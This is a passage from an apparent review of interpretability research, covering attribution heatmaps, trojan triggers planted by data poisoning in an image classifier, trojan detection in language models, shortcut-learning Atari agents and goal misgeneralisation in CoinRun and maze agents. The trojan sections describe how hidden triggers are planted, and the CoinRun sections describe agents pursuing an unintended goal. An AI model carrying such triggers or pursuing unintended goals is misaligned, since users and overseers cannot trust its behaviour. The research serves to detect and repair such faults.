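- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest, as a black image usually does.
- The possible models include ones that combine the chosen response within the range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The proof uses models whose shape outside the range has been adjusted to give the required score. Training might never produce models like these, so the theorem doesn't prove that heatmaps of real networks are useless. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether the output would rise or fall with a feature, and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing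 in nearly every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test is rather harsh, because it evaluates single pixels and people read heatmaps by region.

The theorem leaves some useful options. Attribution gives the right answer for linear models, and the plain gradient does so for sufficiently small changes. In the "exactly one" network, the gradient at (1, 1) is −1 for each input, which correctly shows that both matter. A developer can also change the input, run the model again and look at the output. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. According to a formula in the paper, five random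 changes detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten pixels at once takes about 20,000 changes, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

Correlated features also make heatmaps less reliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions when the features are correlated, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on either of them, so a faithful ranking can change whenever a developer retrains the model. A developer checking a repair may therefore see the heatmap change for reasons unrelated to the fault.

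### Searching for hidden triggers

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that explanation tools should be judged by whether they help people find bugs. It notes that these tools have discovered few previously unknown bugs, partly because of methods that can only explain a model's behaviour on images the developer already has. If those images include the failures, the developer may do just as well by looking at the failures directly.

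The test uses trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. The researchers planted 12 trojans in a classifier with 1,000 categories by altering a small part of its training data. Four triggers were small pictures inserted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time. Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

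The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, in which the images already contained an inserted picture and the heatmap only had to highlight it. Even so, only one method, occlusion, consistently beat an edge detector. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Five other methods, including the plain gradient and a sampled version of Shapley values but not integrated gradients, were modestly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion has weaknesses, particularly with very small or large features and with combinations of features. But it is about the simplest of the 16 methods, and it is close to the repeated querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

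In the harder version, no images containing the trigger were available. The researchers used nine other methods to try to reconstruct it from the network alone, for instance by adjusting a patch until it reliably produced the wrong answer. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Even with the best methods, people chose correctly less than 50% of the time, and no method worked in general when the trigger was a visual style.

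Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly, so real bugs may be harder to find. They are also unsure how much failing on 12 trojans should count against a tool. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which extended the test to 16 trojans, calls the test a basic sanity check because many real bugs may not resemble trojans.

Researchers have also looked for planted faults with methods other than heatmaps. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, found that linear probes identified trojans effectively in a 2024 round of tests on language models. The programme also produced FEUD, a tool for image classifiers that reconstructs a trigger, describes it in words and then uses an image generator to make it easier to recognise.

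### Narrow questions with checked answers

A defender of attribution can accept most of these results and still argue that heatmaps work when the question is narrow and someone checks the answer. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise in their 2022 study that a developer who suspects a visible shortcut should draw the heatmap for an image that contains the shortcut, and for the answer the shortcut is thought to trigger.

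*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) recommends testing several attribution methods for faithfulness on the model being explained and using the one that does best. On a model with a planted shortcut, a smoothed variant of integrated gradients did better than the original.

False alarms are the main weakness of this defence. A heatmap may highlight a tag that the network ignores, so it can't confirm even a narrow suspicion on its own. The developer still has to edit the image and run the network again. A developer who already suspects the tag could do this without heatmaps, by removing the tag from a hundred images and counting how many answers change.

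Heatmaps are more useful when developers do not yet suspect a particular shortcut, provided that the inspected images contain the shortcut and it occupies a visible area. The aeroplane example from Lapuschkin and colleagues is probably the best evidence for this. Few developers would think of editing the padding around a photograph, and the researchers did so only because the grouped heatmaps had highlighted it.

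## Explaining and correcting agents that play Atari games

Researchers test deep reinforcement learning agents on games for the Atari 2600, an old home console, more often than on any other benchmark. The agent receives the screen as input, chooses joystick moves and earns rewards based on the score. People know what a good player should pay attention to in these games, and researchers can alter a game to test whether an agent pays attention to the same things. Heatmaps are harder to interpret for these agents than for image classifiers, because people use them to explain a strategy that spans hundreds of frames rather than a single classification.

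### Blurring parts of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a form of occlusion to measure how much an agent's choice depends on each part of the screen. Covering a patch with a grey square would add edges that don't belong in the game, so they blurred the patch instead:

altered frame = I·(1 − M) + A·M

I is the original frame and A is a blurred copy of it. M is a mask that is largest at the chosen point and fades towards 0 around it, so only that neighbourhood looks blurred. If the ball is there, the network gets less precise information about its position. The researchers ran the network on both frames and calculated

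score = ½·Σ(output before − output after)²

The outputs are the numbers, one per action, that the network converts into action probabilities. Suppose they are 2, 0.5 and 0 for up, down and stay. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1.5 and 0, the ball's location scores ½·(1 + 1 + 0) = 1. If blurring an empty corner changes only the 2, to 1.9, the corner scores 0.005. The agents also estimated the value of each state, and the researchers drew separate heatmaps for those estimates.

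In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from the heatmaps that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game was predictable, and that it had overfitted to this opponent. From watching it play, they had thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But as the ball approached, the heatmaps highlighted little except the agent's paddle, and after the winning shot they highlighted only the ball.

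They gave similar accounts of two other games. In Space Invaders, they thought the agent was aiming at individual aliens instead of spraying shots at the group. In Breakout, a player can knock a tunnel through a wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. The heatmaps for the value estimates suddenly highlighted the place where the tunnel would be and kept highlighting it until the tunnel was finished.

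The researchers also trained new agents to copy a strong agent, and gave them a shortcut by adding pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the strong agent's preferred move. Control agents received random pixels in the same place. The two kinds of agent looked the same when playing, but their heatmaps clearly differed. Of 31 students who watched both kinds play Breakout, 11 correctly judged that the control agent had the more robust strategy. When they watched again with heatmaps, 18 did. Everyone saw the videos without heatmaps first, so part of the improvement may come from watching a second time.

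Heatmaps of a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent highlighted the corridors it had cleared but not the ghosts chasing it, so Greydanus and colleagues looked at the rewards. They noticed that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it. They thought this explained the behaviour, but they did not add a penalty and retrain the agent to test this.

### Turning heatmaps into predictions

Most claims of this kind went untested. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that relied on heatmaps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with an experiment. The original papers reported that all three experiments supported the claims:

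- A Ms. Pac-Man agent that seemed to have memorised its route ignored an extra pellet placed beside it.
- A Space Invaders agent with a habit of shooting from the left kept doing so after the researchers inverted the formation of enemy ships, and failed to clear them.
- A Seaquest agent that seemed to ignore its submarine's oxygen gauge did die mostly of suffocation.

Atrey and colleagues did not test the other 43 claims, including those Greydanus and colleagues made about Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, so it is unknown how many are true.

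They did test three hypotheses of their own, which they formed by watching heatmaps of agents playing Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. Moving the bricks produces a normal screen, whereas blurring a patch produces an image the game would never display.

| Hypothesis | Test | Result |
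|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at tunnels | Move the bricks, and the tunnel with them, sideways | The tunnel's score fell when it moved left and rose when it moved right |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the displayed score | The agent earned less, but the heatmap scores hardly changed |
| The Amidar agent recognises nearby enemies and avoids them | Move enemies closer or further away | Distance had almost no effect on an enemy's heatmap score |

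None of the three hypotheses held up as stated. The second result is the most interesting because changing the displayed score harmed the agent, usually by making it die earlier. The heatmaps correctly showed that the display mattered, but they looked similar whether the agent was playing well or badly, so they could not show how the agent used it.

The first and third tests measured heatmaps, not the agent's moves. They show that brightness on a tunnel or enemy doesn't mean what people assumed, but the agent might still aim at some tunnels and avoid enemies. The researchers also tested only one type of agent on two games. They advise using heatmaps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment, which fits the evidence from image classifiers.

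### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In 2024, researchers discovered a fault in Pong agents by using a different type of agent, one that people could read. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions pass through concepts that humans have named. Such a layer of concepts is called a concept bottleneck. Their agents, called SCoBots, make a decision in three steps:

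1. An object extractor converts the screen into a list of objects, with properties such as type, position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, or an object's speed.
3. An action selector chooses a move from these numbers. It begins as a small neural network trained with PPO, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow.

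In one Pong situation, the tree chose its move by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball up and down with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

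The tree came from a SCoBot, so it didn't show whether ordinary deep agents used the same shortcut. To find out, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to about the level of random play. The deep agents' heatmaps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a good player. All three objects probably did affect the output, but the heatmaps didn't show that the agent was using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

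Hiding the opponent might also confuse an agent that follows the ball, because the screen looks unfamiliar. A second test avoids this problem by keeping everything visible. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters Atari games by overwriting the console's memory while a game is running. In its "lazy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit it, so the opponent's position is misleading only while the ball is coming towards the agent. The average score of PPO agents fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. New agents trained on the lazy version scored 18.1 on it, so the altered game is not too hard to learn.

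Human players' average score barely changed between normal Pong (−13.7) and the lazy version (−12.2), whereas the faulty agents' scores fell sharply, to about the human level.

### Removing the opponent from the agent's concepts

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agents, which could then no longer use the shortcut.

| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | With the opponent invisible |
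|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | About the level of random play |
| SCoBot with all objects | 17.2 | About the level of random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Still able to play |

Random play scores −20.7 in ordinary Pong. The three scores in ordinary Pong differ by less than the variation between runs, so the repair did not measurably worsen ordinary play. The repaired SCoBots often won with steep shots that the opponent could not catch, a tactic that does not require knowing where the opponent is.

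Another repair left the opponent in the list but added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. These agents did not depend on the opponent either. The extra reward also made it easier to start learning, because a new agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

Pong has only three moving objects, so a developer could have found the fault with a simpler test, hiding or freezing each object in turn. Erasing the opponent's paddle from the training images might also have repaired a deep agent, although Delfosse and colleagues didn't try this. A readable tree should help more in games with many objects, where a developer can use it to choose which ones to test first.

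The main drawback of a concept bottleneck is that someone has to supply the concepts. These experiments used software that reads object positions almost perfectly from the game's memory, which a robot with a camera couldn't do. To imitate a worse detector, the researchers made the software miss 5% of objects and added errors of a few pixels to the positions. Agents that still used a neural network to select actions learned about as well as before, except in Kangaroo. The list of objects also didn't suit games like Ms. Pac-Man, because it couldn't describe a maze.

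People also have to decide which concepts to keep for each game. With this pruning, training took about seven and a half hours on average, compared with nearly eleven for deep agents. Without it, training averaged about twelve and a half hours, and Seaquest took 25. The concepts also have to include useful relations. When the researchers removed the relations, the decision trees did worse in six of nine games, because a tree can't easily calculate a distance from two positions.

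In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so the SCoBots learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch. An extra reward for moving towards the joey made them complete the level. In Skiing, the researchers rewarded the agent according to its distance from pairs of flags to get it to ski between them, but it learned to stop there. They then added a reward for speed. These repairs required object positions to calculate the rewards, and a deep agent could probably have benefited from the same rewards.

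### Easier games that agents fail to play

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested trained agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games to find out whether Pong was an isolated case. Most of the variations should make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. The agents included DQN (a deep version of Q-learning), PPO, and IMPALA (which collects experience from many copies of a game at once).

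| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road, so the version with stopped cars should be trivial. About 130 people also played, each practising one game for 10 to 15 minutes before trying the original and a variation. Human scores rose in 13 of 15 games, while IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of them. SCoBots lost the least overall, about 20%, but many changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores.

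Blüml and colleagues' conclusion that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts seems too strong, because a drop in score can have other causes. A red ball may be unfamiliar to a network that has only seen it in another colour. In Kangaroo, the score depended largely on punching monkeys, so an agent that learned to punch them can no longer use what it learned once they are gone. In the earlier tests by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, PPO agents scored 0 in the version of Kangaroo without dangers even after training on it, while humans averaged 12,200. The agents apparently never found a reward that would have taught them to climb. The Pong diagnosis is more convincing, because researchers identified the cue, tested it and removed it.

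### Important moments and separate rewards

Heatmaps and decision trees usually explain one decision at a time. A policy summary instead shows an agent's general behaviour in a few short clips. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm selects the clips with a measure of importance, which *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If an agent gives its three actions values of 10, 9.5 and 9, the choice hardly matters and the state's importance is 1. With values of 8, 2 and −5, a wrong move would be much worse than the best one, and the importance is 13. As the agent plays, the algorithm keeps a fixed number of the most important states, together with the moments just before and after each of them. The summary can end up with several nearly identical clips. To avoid this, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary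 and keeps the more important of the two.

These values are the agent's own estimates. If an agent wrongly considers all its moves near a cliff equally safe, the importance of those states is close to zero, and the summary may leave out the moment when it falls. Clips can also hide differences between agents, since *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may behave alike in their most important states. It proposes summaries of where the two agents disagree. Saulières describes another approach, which takes the agent to states it did not visit in training and records what its policy does there. This seems better suited to finding shortcuts like the one in Pong.

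Reward decomposition explains a choice by splitting its value according to the source of the reward. The agent learns a separate estimate for each source and adds them up to choose an action. Suppose that an agent in a Pac-Man-like game reaches a junction and has these estimates:

| Direction | Value from dots | Value from ghosts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Right | 9 | −7 | 2 |

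The agent goes left because the extra dots on the right are not worth the danger. Suppose a second agent has the same estimates for dots but zeros in the ghost column. Its totals are 6 and 9, so it goes right. The importance of the junction is 3 for both agents, so HIGHLIGHTS would rank it equally. The clip of the second agent would show it running towards a ghost, and the zeros would explain why. A developer would still have to check whether the penalty for being caught is missing from the rewards, as in Ms. Pac-Man, or the network has failed to learn it.

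*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the two methods, using clips to show what the agent does and separate value estimates for each part of the reward to explain its choices. These estimates reflect how the agent chooses, because it adds them up to pick an action. But developers have to build decomposition in before training, and the reward must have parts that people can name. If the game only supplies a total score, someone has to divide it into parts first.

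### Whether people find the planted defects

Several experiments have tested whether explanations help people notice defects that researchers planted in game-playing agents. In a 2021 study reviewed by Rachum and colleagues, Olson and colleagues hid the pixels showing the position of the player's ship from a Space Invaders agent. They then showed people counterfactual states, which are game screens altered by a generative network so that the agent would choose a different action. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. The images may have helped because the changes that mattered to the agent did not involve its ship. A developer who already suspected the flaw could test for it by moving the ship and seeing whether the agent's action changed.

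Sequeira and Gervasio, in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), argued that clips should show more than the states with the largest differences in value. They trained agents with deliberate weaknesses to play Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road and a river, and asked people to work out from visual summaries what each agent could and couldn't do. ASQ-IT, a more recent tool, lets users ask to see particular kinds of behaviour, watch the result and ask again. According to Rachum and colleagues, it made people better at identifying faulty behaviour. As in ordinary debugging, users can follow up a suspicion instead of relying on clips that an algorithm has chosen.

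People in these studies only had to recognise a defect, which is easier than fixing it. In one of the few studies that included repairs, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) had non-experts use interactive explanations to fix a Super Mario Bros. agent step by step. Few studies compare methods either, a gap that EvalXRL is meant to fill.

### Exact counterfactuals in small games

In a small enough game, a program can find the nearest counterfactuals by exhaustive search, so it doesn't need a generative network to invent them. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, describe a state with a few variables, such as a taxi's position, its passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the total difference in their numerical variables plus the number of other variables that differ. Starting from the state to be explained, the program changes one variable by one step at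 a time and asks the policy what it would do. The search produces two results:

- The **robustness region** contains every state that the search can reach without the agent's action changing.
- The **minimal counterfactuals** are the closest states in which the agent does something else.

In one example, the taxi is on the same square as its passenger, and a fully trained agent picks the passenger up. The robustness region has three states, which differ only in the destination, as expected, since the destination doesn't affect whether a pickup is possible. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changes the action. In another state, the taxi has to drive south to reach its passenger. The fully trained agent does so, with a region of 125 states, while a half-trained agent wrongly drives north, with a region of one state.

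A small region may result from either precision or confusion, so its size doesn't measure quality. Someone who knows the task has to decide which it is. The counterfactuals are easier to use because each shows a specific change that alters the agent's decision. The program queries the policy directly, so the results are exact for the states it checks, though some of those states might never occur in play.

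Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on the taxi game and a small grid world, but did not use it to repair an agent. For Pong, the method would need a list of object positions like the one the SCoBots use. The search could then move the opponent's paddle while keeping the ball in place, and directly test whether the agent's move changes. A full search takes longer as the robustness region grows, so for large games Elashkin and Grumberg offer a version that stops after finding the nearest counterfactuals.

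## The CoinRun agent that pursued the wrong goal

The Pong agents relied on the wrong cue but still scored points as intended. In CoinRun, another video game, agents learned to head for the wrong place, and their training scores didn't show it.

A CoinRun level is a randomly generated strip of platforms. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin, which provides the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

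Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent competently behaves as if it had been trained for a different reward. "Goal" here describes behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure objectively whether a system has goals, either from its behaviour or its activations. But a developer doesn't need to settle that question to count how often an agent runs past a coin.

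In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained such an agent, which collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved right and jumped at random, without using the screen, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it was seeking the coin, and the remaining 3.63 points may reflect its skill at avoiding hazards. In one recording, the agent leaves the coin behind, still visible, and keeps jumping against the right-hand wall.

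Varying the coin's position a little during training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents missed it roughly a third as often as before, and more variety helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for their agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

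The same kind of repair worked less well in a maze game where the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese somewhere in a region at the top right of the maze, and varied the size of that region. The agents kept using the location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

### Why the reward could not reveal the fault

Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for touching the coin and another gives 1 point for reaching the right-hand end. In the original training levels, the coin is at the right-hand end, so any way of playing earns the same under both. Training uses only the reward, which doesn't favour pursuing the coin over pursuing the right-hand end. A developer wouldn't notice the problem from the learning curve or from a test on new levels from the same generator, because both would show good results.

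Which of the two goals the agent learns then depends on what the network picks up more easily. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "move right" was simpler to learn. In another maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces part of this preference to the way the images encode colour, and finds that the behaviour can change with the random seed. An explanation of one trained agent may therefore be false of another that differs only in its seed.

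A rough calculation shows how little reward is at stake when 2% of the coins move. Suppose that an agent that always runs right completes every ordinary level and hits a moved coin by accident 55% of the time. Its average score is

0.98·1 + 0.02·0.55 = 0.991

compared with 1 for an agent that always goes to the coin. Training can exploit a difference of 0.9%, but someone looking at the learning curve would probably miss it.

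### Reading a CoinRun agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the inside of a CoinRun agent in detail before this fault was known. The agent failed only about 1 level in 200. Its network takes in one small image at a time and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value. Since the coin is the only reward, this value is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level.

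The network has five convolutional layers. Each applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image, and one detector's activations form a grid called a channel. Hilton and colleagues focused on the third layer, which has 32 channels, because its features were the easiest to interpret.

They began by factorising the activations. They recorded a few thousand frames of play and made a table A, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. They then looked for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers, whose product is close to the original:

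A ≈ W·H

Each row of H is a feature, a fixed mixture of channels, and W records how strongly each feature appears at each position. To find out what a feature detects, the researchers looked at the parts of the frames where it was strongest. Some features responded to coins, others to buzzsaws, long walls or enemies moving left. Most features consisted almost entirely of one channel.

Next, the researchers applied integrated gradients to the third layer instead of the pixels to find out which features affected the value estimate, using a baseline with every activation at zero. Coins usually had positive scores, while buzzsaws and enemies usually had negative ones. Factorising these scores instead of the activations gave more useful features, because a channel can be very active without affecting the output.

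By displaying the scores over a recording of the game, Hilton and colleagues could usually work out why the agent had failed. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so it could not take the hidden buzzsaw into account, and the agent drifted into it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy.

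They also searched for moments when the outcome of an action differed sharply from the agent's estimate, and found two images that the agent had misread. In one, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature and raised the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%. In the other, the crouching agent itself activated the buzzsaw feature, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Both errors lasted a single frame and did not affect the agent's actions.

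These examples were hand-picked, so Hilton and colleagues also tested their reading by editing the weights. If a feature really detects buzzsaws, then an agent that can't use the feature should run into buzzsaws more often and otherwise play as before. For a feature with direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by the matrix

P = I − v·vᵀ/‖v‖²

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along v. With two channels and v = (1, 0), for example, the activations (3, 2) become (0, 2). They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had collided with when it failed.

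| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

As the researchers predicted, the buzzsaw edit raised collisions with buzzsaws about 34-fold and left other failures about the same. The enemy edit was a little less precise, since collisions with enemies moving right also rose eightfold. Hilton and colleagues note that enemies can turn around, which may explain this.

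The last row of the table shows how incomplete the interpretation was. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, but the edit raised it by only 12, or 39% as much. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The edits also deliberately made the agent worse, and Hilton and colleagues leave open whether the same technique could improve an agent.

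### Readable features and varied levels

Hilton and colleagues noticed that they could interpret features only in agents trained on many different game levels, so they proposed the diversity hypothesis: interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. A network trained on few game levels can memorise what to do in each one, but a network trained on many has to detect things that recur, such as buzzsaws, which people tend to have names for.

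To test this, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents with each number. Two researchers then judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. The table gives averages over the agents and the judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
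| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features readable and the other called 8.75% readable. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was obvious.

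The location of the readable features also supports the hypothesis. They were in the layer that detects objects, and CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns and its rules are simple, and the layers before and after were much harder to read.

Even after the researchers retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork, one standard technique still failed. It adjusts an image until the image strongly activates a chosen neuron, and for CoinRun it produced only clouds of colour. Using five convolutional layers instead of twelve helped to concentrate the object features in one place. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven".

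Some later evidence from image models is consistent with this. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that networks can learn from fairly limited data to distinguish individual concepts, but represent them as separate, linear directions only after training on many different combinations. A linear probe can find such directions more easily, but that doesn't necessarily make them readable to a person.

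### Steering the mouse in the maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always in one of the 25 squares in the top right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to nearby cheese, so it seems to have had two goals, the cheese and the corner, whose influence depended on the maze.

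About halfway through the network, the researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze.

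They also tried steering. They made a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They made a vector for the top right corner in a similar way, by changing how far up the maze extended.

| Change to the activations | Effect on the mouse's choice |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
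| Add the cheese vector | No effect |
| Add the corner vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | No less likely to head for the corner |

The fault to repair is that the mouse goes to the corner when it should go to the cheese. The two changes that worked both make this fault worse, and the two that should have corrected it did not. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so it may be closer to the buzzsaw edit than to a change of preference.

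The researchers also could not send the mouse wherever they liked. Squares far from its usual route to the corner were harder to target. Even editing all 11 channels was less effective than moving the real cheese, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

The agent trained on the single-goal maze may also have been unusually easy to interpret. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in order. Its first layer had separate channels for detecting some of the keys, but in later layers the same channels responded to all three, at different strengths. The agent had trained on an unlimited supply of random levels, so varied training doesn't guarantee that each object keeps its own interpretable channel.

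Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer changed which key this agent took first. In a test maze with all the keys within reach, it took the blue key first 93% of the time before the edit and the green key first 94% of the time after it. According to the thesis summary, however, such an edit may work through a different mechanism from the one the agent normally uses to choose.

### Whether reading the network would have found the fault

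Someone who read Hilton and colleagues' analysis in 2020 would probably have concluded that their agent was going for the coin. It had a clear coin feature, and seeing a coin raised its estimate of success. When researchers later ran this same agent on levels with moved coins, it ignored them and ran to the end. (They used a slightly different version of the game, so the screen was unfamiliar in other ways too.)

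The analysis could still have been right about the network. An agent can detect coins and raise its value estimate when it sees one, yet choose its actions by a rule that amounts to "move right". Hilton and colleagues described the underlying ambiguity, but in a discussion of odd attribution scores, not as a warning about goals. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. These two solutions are nearly indistinguishable on the training levels.

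Langosco and colleagues ran into the same problem with heatmaps of their own agent's value estimate. The end wall was at least as bright as the coin, but they couldn't tell from this whether the coin also mattered. They got a clearer answer by comparing 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The value estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

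Someone who read the agent's value estimate perfectly would still have predicted its behaviour wrongly. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it. The part of the network that chooses actions had learned to move right, even though the part that estimates value had learned to assign a high value to being near the wall.

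One of Hilton and colleagues' tools might have exposed the fault without moving the coin. They edited agents to ignore buzzsaws and enemies, and could have done the same with coins. An agent that only runs right should still complete almost every level after such an edit. But the edits only partly blinded the agents, so the result would have been hard to interpret. Deleting the coin from the screen would be a simpler and more conclusive test.

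A developer would therefore probably not have found the wrong goal just by reading the network. Long walls were on the list of features, which could have helped a suspicious developer choose a test. But the developer would still have had to think of the end of the level as a possible goal, and could then have tested that idea by moving the coin, without reading the network.

### Preventing and predicting wrong goals

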